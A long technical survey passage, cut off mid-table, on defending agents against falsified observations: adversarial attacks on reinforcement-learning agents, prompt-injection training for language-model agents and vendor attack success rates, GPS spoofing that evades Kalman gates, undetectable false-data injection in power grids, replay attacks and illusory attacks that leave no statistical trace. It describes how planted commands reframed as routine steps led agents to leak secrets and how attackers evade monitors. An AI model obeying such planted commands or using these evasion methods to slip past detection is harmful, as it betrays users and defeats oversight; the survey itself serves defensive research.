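Regularization prepares an agent for attacks within a particular budget. In 2024, researchers trained Pong agents to withstand changes of 1/255 and then attacked them with larger ones. At 3/255, the agent trained with the 2020 penalty still scored between 18.7 and 21. At 15/255, or about 6% of the brightness range, it scored between −20 and −21, hardly better than an agent with no defense. WocaR did no better at that budget.

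In Freeway, where the player guides a chicken across a busy road, WocaR's score rose from 12.3 to 21.6 as the same type of attack grew from 3/255 to 15/255. The agent had resorted to moving forward whatever was on the screen, which scores about 21 points in this game. It was robust because it ignored its observations, like the coin toss in the three-state example.

The same researchers tested the agents on a grid in which most falsified positions were also positions the agent could really occupy. Without any attack, an ordinary Q-learning agent scored 157 there, the agent with the penalty scored 21, and WocaR scored −63. These averages come from only ten episodes and varied a lot, and the researchers suspect that loose bounds on the network's output also contributed to the low scores. Still, one would expect this result if neighbouring positions call for different moves, because training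 then teaches the agent to respond the same way to positions it needs to tell apart. A false GPS position poses the same problem, and one response is to use agents that keep a belief about their true position.

### Training language models to ignore planted commands

For text, developers have no natural equivalent of 1/255, so they train models on examples of attacks. SecAlign, a method from 2025, uses pairs of responses. Each example contains a user's request and some data with a planted command. The preferred response, y₊, does what the user asked, and the rejected response, y₋, obeys the planted command. Training reduces

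log(1 + e^(−βm)), where m = log [ π(y₊)/π₀(y₊) ] − log [ π(y₋)/π₀(y₋) ]

Here π(y) is the probability that the model in training gives response y, π₀(y) is the probability for the original model, and β controls how far the two models may differ. At the start of training, m is 0 and the loss is 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the preferred response and halves that of the rejected one, m rises to log 4, or 1.39, and with β = 0.1 the loss falls to 0.63.

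The preferred response is the one the model should give if the command were absent, so SecAlign has the same aim as the penalty for robots. But SecAlign trains the model on a sample of commands rather than searching for the worst text in a defined set B(s), so the model's behaviour on other kinds of command depends on how well the training generalises.

Instruction hierarchies extend the idea to several ranks. The developer's system prompt ranks first and the user second. Text from tools ranks lowest, as *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) notes. The model learns to disregard an instruction that conflicts with a higher-ranked one. Google used related training for Gemini 2.5, which Google DeepMind's *Advancing Gemini's security safeguards* (2025) presented as its most secure model family up to then. According to the company's account, quoted in IT Brief New Zealand, an automated attacker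 generated planted commands aimed at sensitive information, and Gemini learned to ignore them and answer the user's original request. Training against an attacker that searches for weaknesses is closer to ATLA than training on a fixed list of examples.

*The Framing Gap* (Rahman and Kim, August 2026) tested SecAlign on an agent that reads a web page and can send data to outside addresses. The agent held a dummy secret, and the attacker controlled only the page. The small model Llama-3.1-8B, without a defense, obeyed an ordinary planted command in all 20 trials, while the SecAlign version obeyed it in none. But when the page presented sending the secret as a routine technical step, the SecAlign version leaked it in 32.5% of trials, compared with 21.2% for the undefended model.

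Rahman and Kim do not conclude that SecAlign made matters worse, because they put the normal variation between identical runs at about 13 percentage points. That figure seems to be a slip, since their two identical runs had 51 and 64 successes out of 160, a difference of 13 trials but only 8 percentage points. Their caution is still justified, because with what appear to be 80 trials per condition, the apparent worsening could be chance. SecAlign's designers also trained it for answering text requests, not for operating tools, and Rahman and Kim found that its protection did not carry over, at least in a small model.

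Larger models had a similar weakness. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, resisted all ten plainly worded kinds of attack but leaked the secret in 40% of the reworded ones. Removing its instruction not to reveal the secret made little difference, so the model probably mistook the planted step for part of its task rather than deciding to break a rule.

### Rates in the developers' own tests

Developers test how often planted commands succeed and report the results in system cards, the safety-testing documents that accompany new models. For Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reported no successes in 129 browser scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection*. On a broader test from Gray Swan, attackers succeeded 2.0% of the time after 15 attempts, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. Anthropic describes another model, Claude Mythos 5.1, as its most robust to date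 on an external benchmark of planted commands.

OpenAI's figures are similar. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that attacks succeeded against the three GPT-5.6 models 2.94% to 3.77% of the time when the command was in an email, web page, file or tool response. Direct attacks by the user succeeded against one of them, GPT-5.6 Sol, only about 0.05% of the time. Cross's (2026) *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* gives the October score for its successor, which implies that 2.87% of attacks succeeded.

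Google's figure is older and much higher, but it comes from an attack that adapted to the model by repeatedly rewording the planted command and keeping whatever worked. SecurityWeek reports that, in an email task, this attack succeeded 99.8% of the time against Gemini 2.0 and 53.6% of the time against Gemini 2.5, which had received the new training.

These rates can't be used to rank the three companies, because each used different tests, and the type of task alone can greatly change the result. VentureBeat compares two sets of results for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed. When the model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the chance of at least one success within 200 attempts was 78.6%. With safeguards, the 200-attempt figure was 57.1%. If every attempt had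 an independent 17.8% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would have passed 90% after 12 attempts. Some tasks were evidently much harder to attack than others, so an average rate can hide a few tasks on which attacks succeed almost every time.

The contrast is even sharper in the GPT-6 family, where Sol resisted 97% of planted commands in OpenAI's tests, but the coding agents in *When Coding Agents Get Arms* carried out most planted commands. OpenAI and Anthropic have since moved to newer models, described in OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 2026) and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026).

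### Why this training does little against false data

An agent can usually ignore a planted command without losing anything it needs for its task, but it has to rely on the prices, dates or search results that the user sent it to find and act on.

Suppose the shopping agent should buy a pair of shoes at $79 but not at $81, and an attacker changes a true $81 to $79. If the agent sees only the page, it can't tell the false $79 from a genuine one. Let p be the probability that the agent buys when it sees $79. It acts correctly with probability p if the price is genuine and 1 − p if it is false. These probabilities add up to 1, so training that raises one lowers the other by the same amount. The agent can avoid this tradeoff only with more information, such as an earlier observation of the price, a second source or proof of who wrote the page.

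Ranking the sources of instructions does not help either, because a tool's output may have the lowest privilege in the hierarchy and still be the agent's only evidence of the price.

In practice, false data is often less perfect than this, and a model might learn to notice an odd style or an implausible claim. *Beyond Belief* (2026) comes closest to testing whether it can. The researchers gave models false notices and simulated tools for acting on them. Some models acted on notices they explicitly distrusted, and asking them to judge a notice's credibility changed what they did. When models had to rate credibility before acting, fine-tuning reduced harmful actions in response to attacks they had not seen. How much it helped, and how much it impaired legitimate tasks, varied between models. The fine-tuning study covered only two models and did not test an adaptive attacker.

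Training a model to ignore commands in tool output can also make it less willing to rely on tool output that it should use. *RAISED* (2026) describes a model that had to change a user's password. Before defensive training, the model fetched the verification code with its tools and finished the task. After training, it asked the user for the code, although its instructions were to complete the task by itself. SecAlign++, a later version of SecAlign, also caused failures of this kind. They probably occurred because the training contained many examples of tool output that the model should not follow and few of tool output that it should. A model trained with RAISED, which uses the model's own responses as training targets, completed the tasks on which models trained with the other defenses had failed.

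None of this directly measures whether training against planted commands helps against false data. The best indirect evidence is still that the GPT-5.2 agent resisted nearly all planted commands but accepted about half of Choi and colleagues' forgeries, though the forgeries were also newer than the commands. Nobody seems to have published a direct test, which would give one model the same mix of genuine data, false prices and forged records before and after such training.

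## Estimating the true state from the history of observations

A shopping agent that sees only a price of $79 cannot tell whether the price is genuine, but an agent that remembers earlier observations can at least check whether a new one fits them. For example, if a car was 100 metres along a road a second ago and was driving at 10 metres per second, it should now be near 110 metres, and a reading of 150 metres is probably wrong.

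### Prediction and correction

Belief filtering turns this check into a calculation. The agent keeps a belief b(s), the probability that it is in state s. After taking action a, it predicts its new state from the transition probabilities, and then corrects the prediction with the new observation o:

predicted b(s′) = Σₛ p(s′ | s, a) b(s)

corrected b(s′) ∝ O(o | s′) × predicted b(s′)

The symbol ∝ means that the agent rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

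Suppose again that a receiver gives the correct lane nine times in ten, and that the car has a 2% chance of straying into the other lane between readings. If the car starts with both lanes equally likely, two correct readings of "inner" raise its estimated probability of being in the inner lane to 99%. A false reading of "outer" lowers this to 76%, and a second lowers it to 25%. The history therefore protects the car against one false reading but not against two in a row. A filter that assumed a lower chance of straying would resist false readings for longer, but it would also take longer to detect a real lane change.

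### The Kalman filter and its gate

For a position on a line, the belief can be a normal distribution with mean m and variance P. The standard method is then the Kalman filter, which *Notes on Kalman Filter (KF, EKF, ESKF, IEKF, IESKF)* (2024) sets out in one dimension. If the car intends to move a distance u, and its movement has an error with variance Q, the prediction is

m⁻ = m + u, P⁻ = P + Q

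The receiver then gives a reading z, whose error has variance R. The residual r is the difference between the reading and the prediction, and the filter moves its estimate part of the way towards the reading:

r = z − m⁻, K = P⁻ / (P⁻ + R)

new m = m⁻ + Kr, new P = (1 − K)P⁻

The gain K is close to 1 when the prediction is much more uncertain than the reading, and close to 0 in the opposite case. For example, suppose m = 100, P = 3, u = 10, Q = 1 and R = 12. The predicted position is 110 with a variance of 4, so K is 4/(4 + 12) = 0.25. A reading of 114 has a residual of 4, so the new estimate is 111, again with a variance of 3.

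A reading of 150 would move the estimate to 120. To prevent this, engineers add a gate that discards any reading too far from the prediction. The residual has a standard deviation of √(P⁻ + R), here 4 metres, so a gate of three standard deviations accepts readings between 98 and 122. Ordinary error puts a reading outside the gate about once in 370 readings.

A filter cannot discard readings forever. According to ArduPilot's *EKF Failsafe*, which documents an open-source autopilot used in drones, the software ignores a satellite position that differs too much from its prediction, but resets its estimate to the satellite position if the disagreement lasts. This is sensible when nobody is attacking, because a prediction based only on motion sensors gets steadily worse. But it also means that the check only delays a spoofer who keeps sending false positions.

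A spoofer can avoid triggering the gate by moving the false position slowly. Suppose it moves one metre further from the truth at each step. Each accepted reading pulls the estimate a quarter of the way towards the false position, so the residual stops growing once that pull matches the drift. This happens when Kr = 1, or r = 4 metres on average, a third of what the gate allows. After 100 steps, the readings are 100 metres off and the estimate is 97 metres off. In general, a steady drift of v per step produces an average residual of v/K, however large the total error becomes. The attack works because the gate compares each reading with a prediction based on earlier false readings.

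The crew of the spoofed yacht faced this problem. *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management* (2026) describes it for drones, where spoofing that imitates natural drift can escape monitors with a fixed threshold. A vehicle with better motion sensors can use a smaller K, which makes the same drift stand out more. Statistical tests can also look for a bias across many residuals. In *Real-Time Bayesian Detection of Drift-Evasive GNSS Spoofing*, Panda and Guo (2025) instead monitor a drone's estimate of the reward it can still expect. They report fewer missed attacks and false alarms than with conventional detectors.

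### Keeping every state that fits

A Kalman filter assumes a known distribution of errors, which an attacker can change at will. Sun and Zheng therefore drop the probabilities and keep a set M of all the states that are still possible. At first, M contains every state within the budget of the first observation. After each action, the agent works out which states it could have reached from M, and keeps those within the budget of the new observation:

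new M = { states reachable from M by action a } ∩ B(o)

Suppose an agent is on a line of whole-number positions, and the attacker's budget lets it shift each observation by up to 2. The agent observes 5, so its true position could be anywhere from 3 to 7. It moves exactly one step right, which puts it between 4 and 8. It then observes 9, which is consistent with positions 7 to 11. Only 7 and 8 fit both observations, whereas the second one alone would have left five candidates.

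Suppose the agent is really at 7. The table shows what different second readings would do.

| Second reading | Error | Positions left | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0 | {5, 6, 7, 8} | True position kept |
| 9 | 2 | {7, 8} | True position kept |
| 10 | 3 | {8} | Budget broken; agent certain and wrong |
| 11 | 4 | None | Budget broken; attack exposed |

As the readings get worse, fewer positions fit them, and the agent becomes more certain. Eventually no position fits. A small set of possible positions is therefore no sign that the readings are reliable. The true position always stays in the set if the attacker keeps to the budget and the agent's model of its movement is correct. If the set is empty, at least one of these assumptions is false, but the agent can't tell which.

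How well the set withstands drift depends on how precisely the agent knows its own movement. Suppose the first reading is correct and each later reading is one position further ahead of the true position than the last. If the agent moves exactly one position per step, the set excludes the true position from the third false reading onward and is empty at the fifth. If the agent might move zero, one or two positions per step, the set of reachable positions grows by one in each direction at every step, which is enough to keep up with the drift. The set still excludes the true position from the third false reading onward, but it never becomes empty and follows the false readings for as long as the attack lasts.

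### Acting on the belief

The agent takes the action with the best worst case, as in the pessimistic rule described earlier, but considers only the states in M. Suppose there is a pit at position 12. With only the reading of 9, the agent might be at 11, so it would refuse to step right. Once it has narrowed its position to 7 or 8, it can safely take a step. But if the set is {8} when the agent is at 7, the rule provides no caution because it considers only one state.

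Sun and Zheng apply the rule during training as well as afterwards. The regularized agents of the previous section learn to choose actions from true states and then have to choose from false ones when attacked. Here the agent learns the value of actions that it picks under the same uncertainty it will face in use. The training target for Q(s, a) is

R + γ max over a′ of ( min over s̄ in M′ of Q(s̄, a′) )

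where M′ is the belief after the action.

Computing M exactly is impractical when states are continuous and have many dimensions. Instead, a recurrent neural network, which carries information from one step to the next, produces a sample of likely states from past observations and actions. The network learns from a random agent under random attacks, so its sample is not guaranteed to include the true state under a real attack.

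Sun and Zheng tested this version on a grid where the agent looks for gold and must avoid a bomb. At the larger of two attack budgets, the full method scored 176 on average. An ordinary agent that acted on a single estimated state scored 45.7, and an agent that used the worst-case rule without the history scored −71. When an observation is badly falsified, an agent that considers the worst case over every nearby state finds few acceptable actions, while an agent that relies on its belief without pessimism is sometimes wrong. The −71 somewhat understates what pure pessimism can do, because Sun and Zheng trained that agent with beliefs and removed them only for the test. The full method's advantage was smaller under another attack with the same budget, where it scored 114, not much better than the ordinary agent's 98, and both scores varied widely between episodes.

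### Cleaning images

For games played from pixels, Sun and Zheng use a diffusion model, a neural network that learns to remove noise from images. They trained it on frames from a game without an attacker. When their agent receives a frame, it adds a little noise, and the model then removes noise in several steps, including much of the attacker's. The agent repeats this to get several cleaned frames and uses them as its belief about the true state.

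In Pong, this agent scored between 19.3 and 19.7 under three types of attack that could change each pixel by up to 15/255, a budget that had defeated the regularized agents. It had trained against changes of only 1/255, so its designers didn't need to know the attacker's budget in advance. Nearly all of the benefit came from cleaning the frames, since an ordinary Q-learning agent with cleaned frames scored 18.8, while the worst-case rule without cleaning scored −21. The agent ran slowly and scored slightly lower without an attack (19.9 instead of 21). An agent using a faster diffusion model still scored between 18.2 and 21 at the same budget.

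### False images that fit the history

Cleaning works because pixel noise produces frames that the game would never show. In November 2025, Sun, Zheng and two colleagues published *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning*, which presents SHIFT, an attack that avoids this weakness by showing the agent realistic images of a state it is not in. SHIFT has no fixed limit on how much a pixel may change. The attacker knows the agent's policy, its defenses and the true state at every step.

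The paper illustrates its two variants with a car approaching a pedestrian at a crossing. SHIFT-O removes the pedestrian and leaves the rest of the scene unchanged. SHIFT-I shows an imaginary journey in which the car has already passed the crossing. In both cases the car drives on when it should brake.

The table gives average scores for the agent that cleans its images. In the "quarter" column, the attacker falsified at most a quarter of the frames. AirSim is a driving simulator.

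| Game | Ordinary agent, no attack | SHIFT-O, every frame | SHIFT-O, quarter | SHIFT-I, every frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21.0 | −20.6 | −9.2 | −21.0 |
| Freeway | 34.1 | 21.8 | 28.0 | 10.6 |
| Doom | 75.4 | −116.4 | 64.0 | −303.0 |
| AirSim | 40.3 | 18.8 | 17.8 | 4.8 |

The agent that the noise had barely affected in Pong now lost nearly every point. According to the paper, SHIFT cut rewards by more than half against all the defenses tested, including another diffusion method that conditions on past frames. But its results include an exception in Freeway, where two regularized agents lost only about 40%. Their lowest scores, 19.4 and 20.2, are close to what an agent gets without using the screen, so they may have lost less because they relied less on it.

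The researchers describe such attacks by three properties:

- *Semantic change*: the false image shows a different state, such as an empty crossing.
- *Historical alignment*: the state it shows could have followed from what the agent observed before.
- *Trajectory faithfulness*: the recent observations stay close to the true states.

They claim that existing attacks achieve only two of the three. Small pixel noise fits the history and stays close to the truth, but it does not change what the image shows. SHIFT-I changes the meaning and fits the agent's false history, but it moves further and further from the truth. SHIFT-O stays closer to the truth but doesn't fit the history, for example when a pedestrian vanishes between two frames. They observed this in known attacks but did not prove it, and the paper leaves open whether a new attack could do better on all three.

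SHIFT-I is the visual counterpart of slow GPS drift. Every observation is false but agrees with the ones before it. An agent can discover the attack if it sees even one true state before the damage is done. SHIFT-O leaves a clue in the history, but it is hard to notice that something has wrongly disappeared from a busy street.

An agent that works from images usually has to learn its transition model too. This model, often called a world model, contains an encoder, which compresses the current image, and a predictor, which predicts what will follow an action. *Toward Adversarially Robust World Models* (Rathbun, Nöther et al., 2026) shows that small changes to the image can make the model wrong about where the agent is, and even about what its actions will do. The paper also proves that making the predictor robust is not enough. If an attacker can make the encoder give two different states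 the same code, and some action leads to different results from those states, no predictor can be right about both. Training the encoder against attacks made all four world models studied more robust. The paper's attacks stay within a limit on pixel changes that leaves the true state recognisable, so this training does not address images like SHIFT's.

### What language-model agents can check against

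A car's transition model comes from physics. A shopping agent has no model as precise, because a shop really can cut a price by a third overnight. If the agent saw a price of $120 yesterday and sees $79 today, it has reason to check again, but the history doesn't justify rejecting the new price.

There is little evidence on belief filtering for such agents. Nobody seems to have tested a full filter, with prediction and correction, against an attacker who keeps false data consistent with what the agent has already read. Some papers propose ways to build one. *Belief-State Engine* (2026) keeps the belief in a separate program and shows the language model only the belief, never the raw history. One reason is that a language model can act differently on two histories that support the same conclusion, merely because they are worded differently. In *Belief at Risk* (2026), a language model reads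 documents and tool results and estimates the probability of each hidden state, and a Bayesian filter combines these estimates over time. A setting limits the weight of the estimates because they may be overconfident. But if the model finds a forged document convincing, the filter will receive it as strong evidence. The designer also has to list the possible states beforehand, which is feasible for a narrow task but hardly for the open web.

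The closest thing to a tested prediction step was built for agents that operate apps. A login screen is normal after a tap on "Sign in" but suspicious after a tap on "View order", even if the two screens are identical. In *Right Screen, Wrong Transition*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 1.85 million real screen changes to predict a compressed description of the next screen from the current screen and the agent's action. The more the actual screen differs from the prediction, the higher the warning score. They tested the model on 222 login screens, each shown once after a fitting action and once after an unrelated one, so a detector that looked only at the final screen could do no better than chance. The model gave the wrong transition the higher score in 98.7% of comparisons, roughly matching the best general-purpose models in the test, and took about 17 milliseconds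 per decision.

The same surprise score could not separate hijacked transitions from harmless mismatches (51%, where chance is 50%). A simple classifier trained on how the screen differed from the prediction, and not just by how much, reached 95%. The hijacked examples used login screens from unrelated sessions, but a real attacker could show a false login screen just after the user's agent taps "Sign in", when the model expects one. The study did not measure how hard it is to forge an expected screen. A checking model can also create new risks. *False Prophets* (2026) points out that a world model that keeps an agent's whole history may reveal secrets the agent has since deleted.

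Other defenses predict only what kind of information should arrive. *PIPES* (Kariyappa, Klingler and Suh, 2026) checks each part of a tool's response before the agent reads it. It removes a part if the content is not of the kind that part should contain, given the tool's design or the agent's reason for calling it. For example, a restaurant's own description may list its dishes but should not state the rating that the delivery platform gave it. *PIPES* also removes a part if it comes from a less trusted source and contradicts a more trusted one.

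The attacker in these tests controlled one part of a response, had ten attempts per task and could read the defense's reasoning after each failure. With PIPES, the attacks' average success rate fell from 84.7% to 2.3% for an agent built on Gemma 4 31B, and from 21.6% to 1.1% for one built on GPT-5.6 Luna. Performance on ordinary tasks did not fall on average. These are the strongest results of this kind, but they cover only sources that overstep their role. Kariyappa and colleagues acknowledge that a plausible false value passes if it comes from the expected source and nothing more trusted contradicts it. For example, a false price that a seller enters in the price field would pass. *Attacks by Content* (Schlichtkrull, 2025) argues that agents need automated fact-checking for such claims, in which they look for outside evidence and judge how trustworthy the source is.

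An agent can sometimes work out what a tool should have returned. Jegatheesan and Lihinikaduarachchi (2026), in *When Tools Lie*, gave two Claude models 31 mathematics problems and corrupted at most one tool result in each. Accuracy fell from 100% to 72.4% for Haiku 4.5 and 81.5% for Sonnet 5. When the software made the models reconsider before submitting an answer, both returned to 100%. When checking was optional, accuracy stayed between 79% and 85%, largely because the models often skipped it. They called one optional checker in only 7 of 54 corrupted runs, and answered correctly in all seven. However, the problems were easy enough to solve without tools, and repeating a call returned the correct result, so the full recovery may not carry over to harder tasks or persistent attacks.

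Tao and Yin (2026), in *When Tools Silently Lie*, separated the effect of checking from the effect of getting better data. Their agents answered questions about tables while a program altered the tools' output but not the tables. This lowered the success rate on 118 tasks by 26 to 39 percentage points across three agent frameworks running a GPT model. In a separate comparison with Claude Haiku 4.5, where the program altered only one result per task, the agent succeeded 89% of the time in a single attempt. Starting over raised this to 100%, while asking the agent to verify its first answer gave 90%. The automatic scoring probably exaggerates the difference between these two methods, since human graders found them equal on a sample of 20 tasks.

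The data available on the second attempt mattered far more than the instruction to check. In a controlled test on 24 tasks whose first results were all false, agents that then received true data gave the right answer in 95 of 96 second attempts, whether they reviewed their earlier work or started over. When the new data was also false, they were right in none of 96. Tao and Yin also ran 1,572 trials in which the program could corrupt the checks too, and found 101 cases where an agent checked a false answer and adopted it anyway. In 78 of these, every relevant check had returned corrupted data.

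## Detecting corrupted observations and the limits of detection

A belief filter reduces the harm from inconsistent readings, but a designer may also want the agent to detect when someone is falsifying its observations, so that it can stop or call a person. Franzmeyer and colleagues recommend detection as a further defense because robust training works poorly against large falsifications. At the larger of the two budgets they tested, ATLA training improved the agents' results by only 8% on average.

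### Testing for an attack

A detector has to choose between two hypotheses: the observations are genuine, or someone has falsified them. It can raise a false alarm or miss an attack, and a higher threshold means fewer false alarms but more missed attacks. If the designer knows how probable a series of observations is under each hypothesis, a theorem of Neyman and Pearson gives the best test, which is to raise the alarm when

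log [ P(observations | attack) / P(observations | no attack) ] > T

No test with the same rate of false alarms misses fewer attacks than the likelihood ratio test. When readings are independent, their log likelihood ratios add up, so many readings that are each only slightly suspicious can together be strong evidence of an attack.

Designers rarely know what an attack will look like, so they often add up residuals instead. In the earlier Kalman filter example, the residuals had a standard deviation of 4 metres, and a false position that drifted by one metre per reading raised their average to 4 metres, well inside the 12-metre gate. A CUSUM (cumulative sum) detector keeps a running total:

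S = max(0, previous S + r/4 − ½)

Here r/4 is the residual in standard deviations. Without an attack, the ½ pulls the total back towards zero, but under this attack the total grows by about ½ per reading. A second total covers drift in the opposite direction, and the detector raises the alarm when either total exceeds 5. The table compares this detector with the gate, assuming that the residuals are normally distributed and their average has settled.

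| Drift per reading | Average wait for an alarm, gate | Average wait for an alarm, CUSUM |
|---|---|---|
| None (false alarms) | 370 readings | 465 readings |
| 1 m | 44 readings | 10 readings |
| 0.25 m | 281 readings | 139 readings |
| 0.05 m | 366 readings | about 430 readings |

At the faster drifts, CUSUM raises fewer false alarms than the gate and detects the attack sooner. But at 0.05 metres per reading, alarms are hardly more frequent than when nobody is attacking. An operator used to false alarms would have little reason to treat one of these differently, and the position would go on drifting.

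Mishra, Shoukry and colleagues (2015), in *Secure State Estimation against Sensor Attacks in the Presence of Noise*, make the task easier by looking only for "effective" attacks, which raise the estimate's error above its normal level by more than a chosen margin over a long enough period. Their detector checks whether the sensors' readings over that period agree with a Kalman filter's estimate. Missing a weaker attack is acceptable because the estimate is still nearly as accurate as usual. The method assumes that the attacker controls a limited number of sensors and that the others are enough to determine the state.

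An alarm is useful only if the agent has something safe to do next. A shopping agent can stop and ask its user, but a drone that flags its position data as corrupted still has to land somewhere. If the agent stops at every alarm, an attacker can halt it by setting off alarms.

### Errors that leave no residual

Adding up residuals helps only if the attack changes them. The classic counterexample comes from power grids, where operators estimate the state of the network from many meters at once. A simplified model is

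z = Hx + e

where z is the list of readings, x contains the voltage angles at the substations, H is a matrix that describes the network, and e is the meters' ordinary error. Software finds the estimate x̂ that fits the readings best and examines the residuals, r = z − Hx̂. Large residuals suggest a faulty or falsified meter.

In *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids* (2009), Liu, Ning and Reiter showed how an attacker can avoid this check. Suppose the attacker adds Hc to the readings, where c is any list of numbers. The operator then receives

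z + Hc = H(x + c) + e

These are exactly the readings the meters would give if the true state were x + c. The estimate moves from x̂ to x̂ + c, and the new residual is

z + Hc − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂ = r

So the attacker can shift the estimate by any amount without changing the residual.

For example, take three substations with a metered line between each pair. Let x₁ and x₂ be the angles at two of them, measured relative to the third. The power on a line depends on the difference between the angles at its ends, so in suitable units the three meters read x₁, x₂ and x₁ − x₂. Suppose the true angles are x₁ = 5 and x₂ = 3, and the meters have no ordinary error.

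| Readings | Estimated angles | Residuals |
|---|---|---|
| 5, 3, 2 (all true) | 5 and 3 | 0, 0, 0 |
| 6, 3, 2 (one false) | 5.67 and 3.33 | 0.33, −0.33, −0.33 |
| 6, 3, 3 (two false) | 6 and 3 | 0, 0, 0 |

A single false reading disagrees with the other two, but a second false reading can remove the disagreement. Liu, Ning and Reiter prove that with m meters and n unknown angles, an attacker who controls any m − n + 1 meters (here, 2) can always find an attack that leaves no disagreement. In a large network, fewer meters may be enough because each meter depends on only a few angles. The attacker also needs to know H, which means knowing how the network is connected and the properties of its lines.

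Lee, Shim and Eun (2018), in *On Redundant Observability*, study the same problem for systems that change over time. They use the security index, the smallest number of sensors that an attacker must corrupt to remain undetectable. Suppose the attacker controls fewer sensors than this and the readings are noisy. If any residual is larger than √p × v, where p is the number of sensors and v is the largest ordinary error a sensor can have, there must be an attack. If none is, the estimate is still within a known distance of the truth.

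In the three-meter example with v = 0.1, any residual above 0.17 proves an attack. If all the residuals are smaller, the estimate is within about 0.63 of the true angles by Lee and colleagues' formula, however an attacker changed one meter's reading. An attacker who controls two meters can still shift the estimate of one angle, or of both equally, by any amount, depending on which two meters they control.

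### Replayed readings and a secret signal

An attacker has to know how the system works to add Hc, but needs to know much less to replay old readings, as Stuxnet did. Mo and Sinopoli's *Secure Control Against Replay Attacks* (2009) showed that in some control systems the residuals under replay soon have the same distribution as in normal operation. A detector that relies on residuals then raises the alarm no more often than it would without an attack.

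They proposed adding a small random signal to the controller's commands and keeping it secret. Genuine sensor readings reflect the current signal, while a recording reflects an older one. Engineers now call this physical watermarking.

Suppose a controller randomly turns a tank's heating slightly up or down at each step, which moves the next temperature reading half a degree in that direction. The controller includes these effects in its predictions, and in normal operation the residuals have a standard deviation of 1 degree. A detector multiplies each residual by the predicted effect, +0.5 or −0.5, and adds up the products. The products average zero in normal operation. Under replay they average −0.25, because the expected change is missing from the reading. After 36 readings, the sum averages −9 under replay, compared with 0 in normal operation, where its standard deviation is 3.

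The watermark keeps the temperature from ever being quite steady, even in years when nobody attacks the plant. Mo and Sinopoli measured a controller's performance with a penalty based on the squares of its errors and control efforts, and found that the watermark increases this penalty in proportion to the watermark's variance. Doubling the signal in the tank example therefore quadruples the added penalty, but it reduces the number of readings needed for the same confidence from 36 to 9.

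A watermark detects an attacker who replaces the readings, but not necessarily one who adds an error to them. In the yacht test, the false position drifted away from the true one but still followed the ship's movements. If the autopilot had steered a secret zigzag, the zigzag would have appeared in the spoofed track. Adding Hc to a power grid's meter readings preserves a watermark in the same way. An attacker who can see the controller's commands can work out the response the sensors should show and include it in the false readings.

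### When no test can work

Franzmeyer and colleagues ask how much damage an attacker can do without giving any statistical sign of the attack. They compare two probability distributions over everything that the agent observes and does in an episode. P is the distribution without an attack, and Q is the distribution with one. If a test has false-alarm rate α and misses a share β of attacks, then

α log( α / (1 − β) ) + (1 − α) log( (1 − α) / β ) ≤ KL(P ‖ Q)

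where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If P and Q are identical, the divergence is zero, and the inequality can hold only if 1 − β = α. The test then detects attacks exactly as often as it raises false alarms, which is no better than guessing. More data or a better detector cannot change this. Franzmeyer and colleagues call such an attack a perfect illusory attack.

They illustrate it with a one-step task. The agent starts in state 1 with probability 1/3 and in state 2 with probability 2/3, and chooses between two actions. It earns 1 on average when it sees the true state. An attacker who always shows the wrong state reduces the average to 0, but the agent then observes state 1 two-thirds of the time instead of one-third.

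This change is easy to detect if the attack continues. An observation of state 1 is twice as likely under the attack as without it, and an observation of state 2 is half as likely. The natural log of the likelihood ratio therefore rises or falls by 0.69 with each observation, and under the attack it rises by 0.23 per episode on average. After about 30 episodes, the observations are typically 1,000 times more likely under the attack than without it.

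The perfect illusory attacker always lies in state 1 but lies only half the time in state 2:

| True state | Shown as state 1 | Shown as state 2 |
|---|---|---|
| State 1 (probability 1/3) | 0 | 1/3 |
| State 2 (probability 2/3) | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Total | 1/3 | 2/3 |

The totals are the same as without an attack, so the agent can see nothing unusual, however many episodes it plays. Its average return is now 1/6. The three returns also determine what a wrong action costs in each state. Call these costs L₁ and L₂. Always lying costs the agent 1, and the illusory attack costs it 5/6:

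(1/3)L₁ + (2/3)L₂ = 1 and (1/3)L₁ + (1/3)L₂ = 5/6

So L₁ is 2 and L₂ is ½. To remain undetectable, the attacker has to tell the truth in a third of all episodes. It can do this in the state where a lie does less damage, so it still causes five-sixths of the possible damage.

The result depends on the assumption by Franzmeyer and colleagues that the agent learns nothing from its rewards during use. An agent that could see its true rewards would soon notice that they averaged 1/6 instead of 1. Perfect illusory attacks also need some randomness in the environment. If the starting state is always the same and every action has a fixed result, only the true observations have the right distribution, so a perfect attack cannot change them.

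In an earlier version of the paper, Franzmeyer and colleagues split detection into three checks. The agent tests whether each observation is a possible state, whether it follows from the previous one with the right probability, and whether older observations help predict the next one when they should not. The last check can need a lot of data because there are so many possible histories to compare. An attacker may therefore avoid detection with false observations that are consistent over short stretches and contain errors only in their long-term patterns.

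### Detectors and people put to the test

For harder tasks, the researchers also trained ε-illusory attacks, which keep the divergence between P and Q below a small limit ε. If ε is 0.01 and a detector has a false-alarm rate of 3%, the inequality above limits its detection rate to about 6% for one episode. Repeating the attack can make it easier to detect, because over 100 independent episodes the divergences add up to 1 and the limit rises to 69%.

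The experiments used four simulated control tasks and gave the agent a detector trained on unattacked episodes. The detector's CUSUM rule was set to raise a false alarm in about 3% of such episodes. The standard attack came from the 2021 work on learned adversaries and was not designed to avoid detection. The perfect illusory attack started from a mirror image of the true starting state and then showed the agent a simulation that responded to its actions. The agent was in effect controlling a simulated robot while the real one moved unobserved. A watermark would not expose this attack, because the simulation would respond to the secret signal too.

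The table shows the share of episodes in which the detector raised the alarm, followed by the agent's average reward. The standard and ε-illusory attacks had the same perturbation budget, while the perfect attack had a much larger one.

| Task | No attack | Standard attack | ε-illusory | Perfect illusory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
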